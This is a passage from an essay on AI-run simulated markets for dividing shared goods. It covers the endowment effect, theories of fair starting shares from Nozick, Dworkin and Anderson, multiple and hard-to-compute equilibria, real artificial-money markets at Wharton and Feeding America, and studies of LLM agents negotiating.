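Part of Ben's gap between $200 and $1,000 comes from his poverty. But even when something is too cheap to affect their wealth, people often ask more to give it up than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect.

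The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990. They first had students at Cornell University trade tokens that each student could redeem for a set amount of cash. The students traded about as much as standard theory predicts, so they evidently understood the rules. The experimenters then gave 22 of 44 students a coffee mug that sold for $6 at the campus shop. Since they handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them most, about half of the mugs should have changed hands, but each of the four rounds produced only one to four trades. The median owner wanted about $5.25 to sell, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

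A follow-up experiment added "choosers", who could take home either a mug or some cash. They faced the same decision as the owners, except that they did not yet own a mug. The median chooser valued the mug at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87, while the median owner wanted $7.12 for it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that owners experience giving up the mug as a loss, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

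Later evidence is mixed. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that selling prices were on average about seven times buying prices. The gap was larger for things people don't ordinarily buy, such as environmental protection or safety. But John List found in 2003 that experienced dealers in sports memorabilia showed little reluctance to trade. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler made the gap for mugs disappear in 2005 by giving participants anonymity, training and paid practice. In 2011 Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used a similar procedure and again found no gap for mugs, but did find one for lottery tickets. Experience and careful instructions seem to remove some of the effect, though probably not for every kind of good. An AI is likely to encounter the gap in disputes over homes, noise and clean air, since few people have practice selling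 those.

Because of this effect, it would matter whether Ana and Ben start with tokens or with weeks at the lake house. If each starts with six weeks of each season and they swap one for one, they should end up with the usual 9 and 3. But if each needs twice the usual compensation for any week they give up, which is roughly the ratio in the first mug experiment, they stop trading when Ana has 7.2 summer weeks and 4.8 winter weeks. Her utility is then 6.51 instead of 6.84, and so is Ben's. Tokens avoid this because nobody has owned a week yet and, as at Cornell, people don't seem to get attached to tokens.

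Krier asks whether agents should correct such biases or represent them faithfully, but leaves the question open. The answer may depend on the case. If Ana received August in a draw last week, her reluctance to sell looks like the students' reluctance to part with their mugs. If she has spent every August at the house since childhood, her reluctance may be a good reason to keep the month, and an AI that corrects for it would be disregarding her history with the house.

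### Keeping what people already have

The simplest baseline is existing ownership. Robert Nozick gave the classic philosophical defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that people are entitled to what they acquired fairly when nobody owned it, and to what they received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. He thought that past injustices require redress, but that holdings need not be equal.

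Nozick asks his readers to start from whatever distribution they think just. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes far richer than anyone else. If the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, Nozick sees nothing to correct. Voluntary trade can also lead to unequal shares at the lake house. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 12 lasting tokens each, and Ben trades Ana six of his for a motorbike. Ana now has 18 and Ben has 6, the split at which he envies her weeks, but it would be odd to take her tokens back while he keeps the motorbike.

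Dworkin could agree, because the motorbike counts as part of Ben's bundle under the envy test. He and Nozick disagree if Ana's extra tokens were a gift from her parents. Nozick treats a gift like any other voluntary transfer, while Dworkin recommends a steeply progressive tax on gifts and bequests.

Nozick's theory is hard for an AI to apply because the titles to most land go back to conquest or theft. Nozick recognised this and suggested that, where the history is unclear, a rule of thumb might be to arrange society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. That would change existing holdings a great deal. His theory also gives little support to a simulated market, because Ana is entitled to Ben's weeks only if he actually transferred them to her, not if an AI predicts that he would have.

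Krier starts with existing rights for more practical reasons. Courts have been working out many of the relevant rights for centuries, and investment would suffer if people constantly renegotiated who owned what. But he relies on democratic systems to change these rights, and he describes those systems as ossified, slow and captured. If he is right about that, an unfair starting point could last a long time while agents trade rapidly from it.

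Krier also expects agents to help people with little bargaining power. He observes that a polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even if the social cost is higher in the favela. The agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and demand a single price, so the polluter couldn't make a separate deal with each resident. But if the residents are poor, the lowest price they would accept may still be far below what residents of the Hamptons would demand.

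### Dworkin's island auction

Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors dividing what they find on an uninhabited island. Everyone receives the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer proposes prices and splits the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. Passing the envy test is not enough for Dworkin. If a divider exchanged everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret and shared them out equally, nobody would envy anybody, but a survivor who hated plovers' eggs could reasonably complain. In the auction, everybody's tastes help determine what is for sale and at what price.

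The story depends on the survivors starting with equal money. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, a debate about Dworkin's theory, Williams and Otsuka cite his remark that the auction "would have no appeal" if the survivors had come ashore with different amounts of money. The survivors get equal clamshells because they have equal claims to the island, which nobody owned before they arrived. If one of them had spent twenty years planting an orchard there, equal clamshells would be harder to justify.

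Dworkin thinks one can't say what an equal share of different things would be without a market to price them. Nine summer weeks and three winter weeks equal three summer weeks and nine winter weeks only because Ana and Ben's bids set the price of each week at one token. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, points out that this is an unusual defence of markets, since people normally treat them as a source of inequality.

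But the prices depend on who takes part. An article from the Mises Institute, which favours free markets, quotes Dworkin's proposal to measure a person's share by "how important, in fact, that resource is for others". At the lake house, the others might be just the co-owner or everyone who would like to rent the place. If holidaymakers would pay $1,000 for a summer week and $500 for a winter week, Ana's weeks are worth $10,500 and Ben's are worth $7,500. Ben might then want some of her summer weeks to rent out, whether or not he likes swimming. *Fair division* research usually looks for allocations that each party finds fair by their own valuation, but *Fair Division with Market Values* (2024) notes that equal division at market value remains very important in real disputes.

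Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that Dworkin misunderstood his own auction and that it has no conceptual connection to freedom from envy. The lake house example supports this view. The even split is inefficient, but it passes the envy test without any auction. The calendar with unequal budgets of 14.4 and 9.6 tokens passes too. Equal budgets are enough to prevent envy, but they need a separate defence, such as the survivors' equal claims to the island.

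Heath also objects that the auction gives the expected results only under highly idealised conditions, so it creates no presumption in favour of real markets. This is less of a problem for a simulated market, since an AI can stipulate many of the conditions. But Lindblom (2015), in *Equality of resources, risk, and the ideal market*, finds that the conditions conflict with other parts of Dworkin's theory. Dworkin's markets presuppose a model without uncertainty, in which one can't hold people responsible for gambles that went badly. Lindblom thinks taking the model seriously would lead to a generous safety net instead of insurance.

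### Expensive tastes

Equal tokens don't give people equal satisfaction. Suppose Ana is so used to luxury that a calendar gives her only half the satisfaction Ben gets from one with the same utility number. To make them equally satisfied, the AI would have to give her about 17 of the 24 tokens. Ben would envy her weeks, and he would be paying for her habits. Dworkin thinks this is unfair because people with equal resources should take responsibility for their expensive tastes. In an example from Reich's doctoral thesis, no society should give a champagne lover more resources than a beer lover.

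The case is harder if Ana has done nothing to make her taste expensive. Suppose Ben comes to like summer as much as she does. Both now spend 9 tokens on summer and 3 on winter, and each gets six weeks of each season. Ana's utility falls from 6.84 to 6, though her tastes and budget haven't changed. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson 1999) describes the argument that it is unfair to make people bear such losses, since they may have chosen neither their tastes nor the price of satisfying them.

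As Anderson presents the reply, a fair claim has to take account of the burden it places on other people. Once Ben wants summer too, each summer week Ana uses is a greater loss to him. With equal budgets, she pays for this whether or not she is to blame. That seems reasonable for summer weeks, since Ben could otherwise complain that Ana was getting a discount for having liked summer first.

### Disability and talent

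Now suppose Ana gets half as much out of the house because she uses a wheelchair and the house has steps everywhere. The calculation is the same, so equal satisfaction still takes about 17 tokens. The philosopher Richard Arneson has argued that a theory neutral between ways of life can't treat the two cases differently. A disability makes it expensive to get around, through no choice of the person's own, much as an unchosen taste for rare champagne makes dinner expensive.

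Most people would want the AI to distinguish disabilities from expensive tastes, and Philippe Van Parijs suggests a way to do so without measuring satisfaction. Someone is due compensation only if everyone would prefer a particular other person's abilities to theirs. The payment then rises until at least one person would prefer the disadvantaged person's abilities and resources, taken together, to the other person's. A taste for champagne would rarely qualify. Anderson objects that many members of the Deaf community don't consider deafness a defect, so under this rule their view would leave every deaf person without special aid. Van Parijs accepts that consequence, arguing that they find their abilities satisfactory without help.

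Dworkin's own answer was hypothetical insurance. Some people may still envy others after the insurance pays out. Whether this fails Dworkin's envy test depends on when one applies the test. Dworkin says people should be equally placed with respect to risk, but need not be equal once the risk has turned into good or bad luck. Otsuka thinks the test should apply to how people end up. He concludes that if a disability is impossible or extremely expensive to compensate, equality of resources would then demand transfers so large that everybody ends up miserable. Dworkin replies that levelling down like this would not show people equal concern, and that nobody could rationally prefer it.

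Otsuka challenges the view that only people's prospects matter. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets 18 tokens. Neither envies the other's prospects before the toss, but one will envy the other's weeks afterwards. If only prospects matter and people could have insured against losing, it is hard to see why Dworkin objected to survivors having different amounts of money. Williams's reading of Dworkin may help. He treats the theory as a guide to what institutions should do, not as a way to rank states of the world, so an illness that nobody can cure is not itself unjust. Unequal tokens are different because the AI could have given each person 12.

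Talent raises the same problem in a larger economy. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) describes Dworkin's aim that shares should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", meaning they should reflect people's choices but not their natural advantages. One could try to achieve this by including everyone's working time in the auction. Suppose Ana could earn $500 a day and Ben $100. Their days are worth $600 together, so each gets a budget of $300. Ben can buy his whole day for $100 and have $200 left. Ana's day costs $500, so even if she buys nothing else, she has to work two fifths of it. She would rather have Ben's leisure and money than her own.

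Dworkin rejected the auction of labour because he thought the talented would envy the untalented and become slaves to their own abilities. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes both claims and argues that much depends on details of the auction that Dworkin left out. According to the article, keeping labour out of the auction allows an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians can't justify. An AI that set budgets according to talent would also have to know what people could earn if they tried, and they would have reason to hide it.

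### Anderson's objection to compensating luck

Anderson rejects the assumption behind these adjustments. She argues against luck egalitarianism, which Arneson (1999), replying to her, defines as the aim of removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. She thinks the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, and that the principles of luck egalitarianism don't express equal respect for them.

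She objects that such theories focus on fair shares at the start and give too little weight to what happens afterwards. In her best-known example, an uninsured driver causes an accident by making an illegal turn. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, he has no claim of justice to the medical care that would save his life. She also argues that these theories treat caring for other people as an expensive personal preference.

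Anderson's point about carers applies to the lake house. Suppose Ben looks after his mother for most of the year and can get away only in summer. He spends all 12 tokens on summer, while Ana spends 9 on summer and 3 on winter. Ben gets 6.9 weeks, all in summer, and Ana gets 5.1 summer weeks and all of winter, more than 17 of the 24 weeks in total. Neither envies the other, and the AI would compute the same calendar if Ben just disliked snow. Anderson would say that his duty to his mother shouldn't count as a taste.

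She also finds compensation for misfortune insulting. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends people cheques with letters explaining that they are untalented, or too ugly to find a partner. She also rejects envy as a basis for claims, because Ben's wish for what Ana has can't oblige Ana to give it to him. She holds that people's market choices, real or hypothetical, "offer no guidance whatsoever" to what citizens must provide for one another. Even if everyone would buy insurance for cosmetic surgery, it doesn't follow that society owes anyone the surgery.

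The complaint about envy is the easiest to answer. According to Pomona College's notes, Dworkin used "envy" as a technical term for a willingness to trade bundles, with no emotional content. Ben can notice that Ana's weeks are better without feeling envious. Christiano (1999) argues more broadly that luck egalitarians need not accept Anderson's description of their view. In *Democratic Egalitarianism versus Luck Egalitarianism*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) finds her critique not very powerful and thinks that many of her objections also apply to her own theory. He also argues that luck egalitarians can often agree with her on particular cases without giving up their position.

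Designers can also limit the damage when a fair start goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues envisage issuing new credits periodically, so that someone who spent badly would not lose their bargaining power permanently. But credits issued next year don't help the injured driver today. Anderson would guarantee certain goods, such as medical care, throughout people's lives, and she wants the remedy to match the injustice. For Ana, who uses a wheelchair, this suggests a ramp rather than extra tokens, which would only buy her more weeks in a house she can't get around.

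Her objection is much stronger against a token market that covers health care or housing than against one that divides holidays. Her view of equality could even give Ana and Ben a reason to adopt equal tokens. She thinks two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. Neither Ana nor Ben has much reason to accept a smaller budget than the other's. Equal tokens would then reflect their equal standing as co-owners, and the case for them would not need a theory of luck.

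### When the dispute is about ownership

All of this assumes that Ana and Ben own the house together. Suppose instead that Ana says her grandmother left her the whole house, while Ben says the will gave him half. They can't settle this by bidding, because how much Ana can pay depends on whether the house is already part of her wealth, which is what they dispute. A simulated market could divide the weeks under either will, but the AI can't use it to find out which will is genuine.

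There may be a right answer, and the AI could look for it by examining the evidence, as a court would. If there isn't enough evidence, it could follow an old rule for dividing disputed property. In an example from the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, two people are holding a cloak. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half to the first, so only the remaining half is in dispute, and they split that equally. The first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter.

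For the house, the rule gives Ana 18 tokens and Ben 6, which leads to the calendar that gives Ana 10.8 summer weeks and 6 winter weeks. She would get the same budget if the AI thought the two wills equally likely and gave each person their expected share. Ben's envy alone is then no objection, because Ana may well own more of the house than he does. But the compromise is certain to be wrong, because Ben's 7.2 weeks are too many if Ana owns the whole house and too few if he owns half. The Mishnah's rule also rewards people for claiming more, since Ben would have got 12 tokens by claiming the whole house.

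Some things, such as the resources in space that Goldstein and Salib discuss, have no earlier owner whose will we could consult, and may go to whoever reaches them first. Goldstein and Salib argue that clear individual property rights in medium-sized bundles tend to work best, even if people get them by arriving first, because common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well and very small shares make deals difficult. Others have raised the possibility of equal shares for everyone alive now and in the future. The philosopher John Locke allowed people to take unowned things if they left enough and as good for others, but according to the Pomona notes, Dworkin's survivors can't rely on this because there isn't enough to go around. Goldstein and Salib's case for first arrival is mainly about growth and welfare, so latecomers could accept all of it and still ask why they should start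 with nothing.

The same difficulty arises when two peoples claim the same territory or holy site. Each may deny that the other has any right to it, so they disagree about the budgets, which must be set before a market can price anything. If Ana believes the house is hers alone, an AI that gives Ben any tokens has rejected her claim before trade begins.

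## Prices: finding an equilibrium and choosing among several

Even after Ana and Ben agree on who owns what, the AI still has to find prices. This has been easy so far because each of them spends a fixed share of their tokens on each season, whatever the prices are. With other preferences, the search may never converge, or it may converge on any of several sets of prices that favour different people.

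### Two ways to find prices

Walras's auctioneer adjusts prices until demand equals supply. One version multiplies each price by the ratio of demand to supply. When the AI tried charging two tokens for a summer week, Ana and Ben wanted only six of the 12 weeks, so this rule would halve the price to one token, the correct price.

In 1959 Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved that gradual price adjustment leads to an equilibrium if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good increases demand for every other. In that case there is only one equilibrium. A year later Herbert Scarf described an economy in which adjustment fails. Three people each own a different good and want to use it with one other good in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Equal prices would clear the market, but from almost any other starting point the auctioneer's prices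 circle that equilibrium forever.

The AI can sometimes avoid trial and error by solving an optimisation problem instead. In the best-known version, which Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published in 1959, it multiplies the logarithm of each person's utility by their budget and looks for the allocation with the highest total, an objective with ethical implications of its own. If Ana gets *S* summer weeks, the part of the total that depends on summer is

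9 ln *S* + 3 ln(12 − *S*),

where 9 and 3 are the tokens that she and Ben spend on summer. This is highest when *S* is 9. At that point, extra summer time would raise the total at a rate of one per week, and this rate is the price in tokens. The same calculation for winter gives Ana three weeks, again at one token each.

The method works when budgets are fixed in advance and doubling a bundle doubles its utility, as it does for Ana and Ben. If people start with weeks instead of tokens, their wealth depends on the prices, so the AI can't set the weights before it knows the prices.

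### One economy with three equilibria

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved that even if every individual has consistent preferences, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. The only restrictions are that it changes without sudden jumps, depends only on relative prices, and keeps the total value of what people buy equal to the total value of what they sell. Total demand for summer weeks could therefore rise when summer becomes more expensive, and several different prices could clear the market. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, but ruling it out requires further assumptions about people's tastes or incomes.

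The graduate textbook *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, contains an example with two people and two goods. To put it in terms of the lake house, let *x* be the amount of summer a person has and *y* the amount of winter. Ana's utility is now *x* − *y*^(−8)/8 and Ben's is *y* − *x*^(−8)/8. Ana starts with 2 units of summer and *r* units of winter, and Ben starts with the reverse, where *r* = 2^(8/9) − 2^(1/9), or about 0.77. If a unit of summer costs *q* units of winter, the market clears when

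*q*^(1/9) + *rq* − *q*^(8/9) = *r*.

This equation holds when *q* is 1/2, 1 or 2. The table shows the results, scaled so that each season has 12 weeks. On this scale Ana starts with about 8.66 summer weeks and 3.34 winter weeks.

| Price of a summer week, in winter weeks | Ana's summer and winter weeks | Ben's summer and winter weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7.32 and 4.01 | 4.68 and 7.99 |
| 1 | 7.67 and 4.33 | 4.33 and 7.67 |
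| 2 | 7.99 and 4.68 | 4.01 and 7.32 |

Ana always wants more summer, but she badly needs about four winter weeks and cares little about any beyond that. Ben has the same preferences with the seasons swapped. When summer is expensive, Ben still buys the summer weeks he needs, so Ana, who sells them, gets richer. She has more of both seasons in the last row than in the first.

All three calendars are Pareto efficient, and both people prefer any of them to their starting weeks. All three also follow from the same tastes and starting shares. An instruction to do what the market would do therefore doesn't determine which calendar to use, and an AI that chooses one is deciding who gains more.

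Running the auctioneer's procedure only hides the choice of equilibrium in the starting price. If that price is slightly above one, the procedure's adjustments raise it to two, and if it is slightly below one, they lower it to one half. A default value in the software would then determine whether the outcome favors Ana or Ben. A real market would also start somewhere, usually from last year's prices, but a simulation of a market that never existed has no earlier prices to start from.

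At every price between one half and two, supply and demand in each season differ by less than two hours, so an AI that accepted an approximate equilibrium, stopping once the calendar balanced to the nearest day, could stop anywhere in this range. The difference between the two ends of the range is worth about two thirds of a week in each season to Ana or Ben.

### Several equilibria with equal budgets

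With tokens, a change in prices no longer makes Ana richer and Ben poorer, which removes one cause of the trouble. For goods with linear utilities, where each extra week is worth as much as the last, equilibrium prices are unique once budgets are fixed. But Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete*, point out that chores can have several equilibria, entirely separate from one another.

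Suppose the lake house needs 12 hours of mowing and 12 hours of boat cleaning. Ana finds an hour of cleaning twice as unpleasant as an hour of mowing, and Ben finds the opposite. In a market for chores, the AI sets a rate of pay for each job, and each person must earn 12 tokens and chooses the least unpleasant way to do it. In the table, Ana's burden is measured in hours of mowing and Ben's in hours of cleaning.

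| Tokens per hour, mowing / cleaning | Ana's work | Ben's work | Ana's burden | Ben's burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 4/3 | 12 hours mowing, 3 cleaning | 9 hours cleaning | 18 | 9 |
| 1 and 1 | 12 hours mowing | 12 hours cleaning | 12 | 12 |
| 4/3 and 2/3 | 9 hours mowing | 3 hours mowing, 12 cleaning | 9 | 18 |

Each row is a competitive equilibrium with equal budgets, and each passes the envy test. In the first row, Ana works 15 hours and Ben works nine, but she doesn't envy him because she would find his nine hours of cleaning just as unpleasant as her own 15 hours. Moving from the first row to the last halves her burden and doubles his.

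Most people would choose the middle row, and a designer could tell the AI to prefer symmetrical results. But that adds a judgement about fairness to the market, and it gives no guidance when people's tastes aren't mirror images. The AI could also draw lots, which gives both people the same chance but may select the first row. It could stay as close as possible to existing prices, but that favours whoever has done well out of them. Or it could choose the equilibrium that is best for whoever is worst off, but that requires comparisons of welfare that a market was supposed to avoid.

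Instead of choosing, the AI could show Ana and Ben all three rows and let them decide. This seems sensible with two people, but they would then be bargaining over who does the extra work, which is the kind of conflict they brought to the AI.

### Goods that cannot be divided

If a good comes only in whole units, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose Ana and Ben have 12 tokens each and both want the only motorboat more than anything else they could buy. At any price up to 12, both want it, and above 12 neither can afford it.

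In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proposed making budgets nearly equal instead of exactly equal, and accepting small mismatches between supply and demand. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a motorboat, a rowing boat, a sheltered mooring and an exposed mooring, and each can use two of the four. Both prefer the motorboat to the rowing boat and the sheltered mooring to the exposed one, but the motorboat matters most to them. Ben gets 12.1 tokens and Ana gets 12. The motorboat costs 12.05, the rowing boat 8, the sheltered mooring 4 and the exposed mooring 0.05. Ben buys the motorboat and spends his last 0.05 on the exposed mooring. Ana can't afford the motorboat, so she buys the rowing boat and the sheltered mooring.

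Ana would prefer Ben's pair, but she would stop envying him if he lost the motorboat. Budish's method guarantees that removing one item from the other person's bundle is enough to end any envy. Since a budget difference of a tenth of a token determines who gets the motorboat, the method assigns these small differences at random.

The guarantee about supply and demand is less useful when people want things in large blocks. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) gives an example in which people receive either 100 units of a good or none. The only allocation within Budish's margin of error gives everyone nothing, although a lottery could give each person a chance at 100 units.

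In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed a market in which people with equal budgets buy chances of getting each item, and a draw then gives everyone exactly one item. An equilibrium always exists, and nobody envies anyone else's chances, though somebody may still envy the winner of the motorboat after the draw.

### How hard the calculation is

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding an equilibrium is easy in this sense for markets for goods with linear utilities, but for many other markets it is PPAD-complete. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution that can be reached by following a path from a known starting point, but the path may be extremely long. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method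 for one would give a fast method for all the others. *The Computational Complexity of the Housing Market* (2024) reports the general belief that no such method exists, and shows that finding an equilibrium in one market for indivisible houses is PPAD-complete.

A small change in buyers' preferences can make equilibrium prices hard to find. In *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) study buyers for whom the value of an extra unit falls in steps as they get more of a good. They show that even finding prices at which every good clears to within 9% of its supply is PPAD-complete. A second paper by the same team, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026), raises this figure to 11% and shows that the problem is still hard when buyers have equal budgets.

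The second paper also considers giving people bundles slightly worse than the best they could afford. A fast method can guarantee everyone at least half the utility of their best affordable bundle. But there is some degree of accuracy that no fast method can reach for all such markets, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. This follows from the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI proved in 2026. The conjecture says that a standard PPAD problem stays hard even if a solution may break a small fraction of its constraints.

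Markets for lotteries have similar limits. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria*, use the same conjecture to show that even a rough equilibrium can be hard to find. Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, show that finding an exact one is as hard as solving a three-player game exactly. They also give a fast method that leaves each person within about 0.076 of their best affordable lottery, on a scale from 0 to 1, if people may overspend by up to 7.6%. The best earlier guarantee was about 0.37. According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), a highly accurate equilibrium is hard to find even when everyone rates items at only three levels, such as useless, acceptable and ideal.

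Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2013), in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium*, proved that finding the approximate equilibrium that Budish's scheme guarantees is PPAD-complete, and that finding a more accurate one can be harder still. The work of 2026 leaves the older hardness results in place and makes approximation look harder. It also adds markets for chores to the hard cases. Liu, Ma and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium in these markets is complete for CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD that also seems to lack fast methods.

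These results all assume that the hard classes really are hard. If P equalled NP, meaning every problem with easily checked answers was also easy to solve, all these approximate equilibria would be easy to find. Just after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought us closer to knowing whether P equals NP.

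This difficulty hardly affects Ana and Ben, because it comes from large numbers of people and goods. It matters more for a whole economy, and it affects real markets too. If no fast method can find an equilibrium, traders probably won't find it quickly either. An AI that did compute an equilibrium for such an economy might be imposing a result that trade would never have reached.

### Two markets with artificial money

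Hardness results concern the worst case, and institutions have run large equal-budget markets successfully. The closest real example of a simulated market is at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes how the school uses it to assign about 1,700 students to up to 350 courses each semester.

Students report how they value the courses, and the computer gives each of them a nearly equal budget of artificial money. It then searches for prices at which the courses fill up when every student gets the best timetable they can afford. This involves solving billions of small optimisation problems, one for each student at each set of prices. The computer simulates all the purchases using the values students reported.

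Budish's theorem allows a total squared error of *kM*/2, where *k* is the most courses a student can take and *M* is the number of courses. With eight courses per student and 300 on offer, the limit is 1,200, so every course could have two students too many or two too few. A school can't seat students in a full room, so Course Match adds two stages. It raises the prices of overfull courses until the students fit, then lets students use slightly larger budgets to take empty seats. Newer software, now in use, has eliminated the mismatch on real course data.

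Wharton previously used an auction in which students placed their own bids. Surveys before and after Wharton replaced it showed large gains in students' satisfaction and in how fair they thought the system was. This is good evidence that a simulated market can work when the goods form a fixed list, everyone has an equal claim, and people can describe their own preferences.

Feeding America, a charity that supplies food banks across the United States, runs a real auction with artificial money. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017), by an economist who helped design the auction, explains that the charity used to offer each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue. The charity knew little about what food banks already had, and once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when its warehouse was full of them. John Arnold, a food bank director on the design committee,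 objected to replacing the queue with a market, saying that he was a socialist and that this was why he ran a food bank.

Since 2005, Feeding America's food banks have bid for truckloads in two sealed auctions each weekday, using a currency called shares. The charity gives more shares to food banks that serve more poor people, and every night it uses the same formula to redistribute the shares spent that day. Small food banks can borrow shares without interest or bid jointly for a truckload. Bids can be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody wants. *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (KBIA, 2025) describes a bidder in Missouri who had just won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

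The prices gave the charity new information. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had more produce than they could use. Food banks with plenty of food bought small amounts of expensive foods or saved their shares, which left more for the others. Compared with the old system, the food-poor group received 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones. Arnold became one of the system's keenest users. A committee set up to hear complaints of unfairness had still not met when Prendergast wrote.

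Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, used bids from 2014 to 2017 to estimate how the old queue would have allocated the same food. He found that the auction was worth as much to food banks as a 32.7% increase in food, and that 87.9% of them were better off on average. An earlier version of the study put the gain at 17.1%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the model.

He attributes 36% of the improvement to bids that show how much a food bank wants a load, and 48% to offering the day's loads together instead of one at a time. In the queue, food banks accepted loads they didn't much need because they couldn't tell what would come next. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from letting people see all their options, which an AI could do without simulating prices.

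Wharton had already decided that students have equal claims, and Feeding America that claims depend on need, so neither needed its market to work out who deserved what. The food banks also trade every day for years, so one that loses today's cereal can bid again tomorrow. But Ana's family gathering falls in a single week, and if she loses that week, she can't bid for it again.

### AI agents that trade

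Delegate markets have much less of a track record. Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could trade without prices. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one, and the agents took turns negotiating swaps. Small groups succeeded, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half the agents got the good they wanted. Barter has long had this problem, because someone who has the good you want may not want yours.

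Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs didn't help much either. The IOUs never became money, even though the agents said in conversation that money would be a good idea. When the experimenters gave them money and an exchange where they could post bids and offers, every agent succeeded. In a run with eight agents, the exchange needed only 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages.

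The experiment shows that language models don't invent good market institutions just because they can describe them. It provides less evidence about planning, because an ordinary program with a list of what each agent had and wanted could have made all the swaps at once. It also provides little evidence about how agents discover prices, because prices stayed fixed in the eight-agent run.

Tomašev and colleagues base their warning that stronger agents get better deals on *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, in which agents for consumers negotiated with agents for businesses. The agents also sometimes overspent or accepted unreasonable offers, so a user could lose money even without a stronger opponent.

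Results from 2026 are mixed on whether better models negotiate better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts when each side had private information. A perfectly rational pair would have agreed within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both. More capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that would have hurt their own side. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and how well it negotiated. Both findings can be true, since a larger model isn't always more capable. The second study also found that buyers' agents did worse against a monopolist whichever model they used, so a good agent can't make up for a weak position in the market.

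It matters whether a stronger agent creates gains or only takes them from the other side. If Ana's agent notices a swap that Ben's agent missed, both owners may benefit. If it only persuades Ben's agent to accept half a winter week instead of a full one for each summer week, Ben loses what Ana gains. Giving both owners the same agent would remove that advantage, but it wouldn't determine which of several acceptable deals the two copies should reach.

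Fast negotiation between agents could also cause problems. Tomašev and colleagues compare it to high-frequency trading and cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading drove share prices down within minutes. This risk is one of their reasons for keeping agents' markets partly separate from the ordinary economy.

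## The hidden objective: what a market outcome maximises

At the lake house, an AI that finds prices by optimisation and an auctioneer who adjusts them step by step arrive at the same calendar. The AI explicitly maximises a total, while the auctioneer has no explicit objective. Under standard conditions, though, every competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights determine how much each person's gains count, and they are usually larger for people who have more to spend.

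### How the weights arise

The economist Takashi Negishi proved this after Arrow and Debreu's work on equilibrium. The proof uses each person's marginal utility of income, which is the utility they would gain from one more token. This is written *m_A* for Ana and *m_B* for Ben.

At the market prices, Ana and Ben each buy summer weeks until another token spent on summer would add as much utility as another token spent on winter. If a summer week costs *p* tokens, a little more summer is therefore worth *m_A* × *p* per week to Ana and *m_B* × *p* per week to Ben.

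Now suppose the AI ignores prices and chooses the calendar that maximises *a_A u_A* + *a_B u_B*, where the *a*'s are weights. It can't raise this total by moving a little summer from one person to the other if

*a_A m_A p* = *a_B m_B p*.

This holds when each weight is one divided by that person's marginal utility of income, because both sides then equal *p*. The same weights work for winter and for any other good. Larger changes don't increase the sum either, provided extra weeks never add more to anyone's utility than earlier ones did. The market calendar therefore maximises the sum with these weights.

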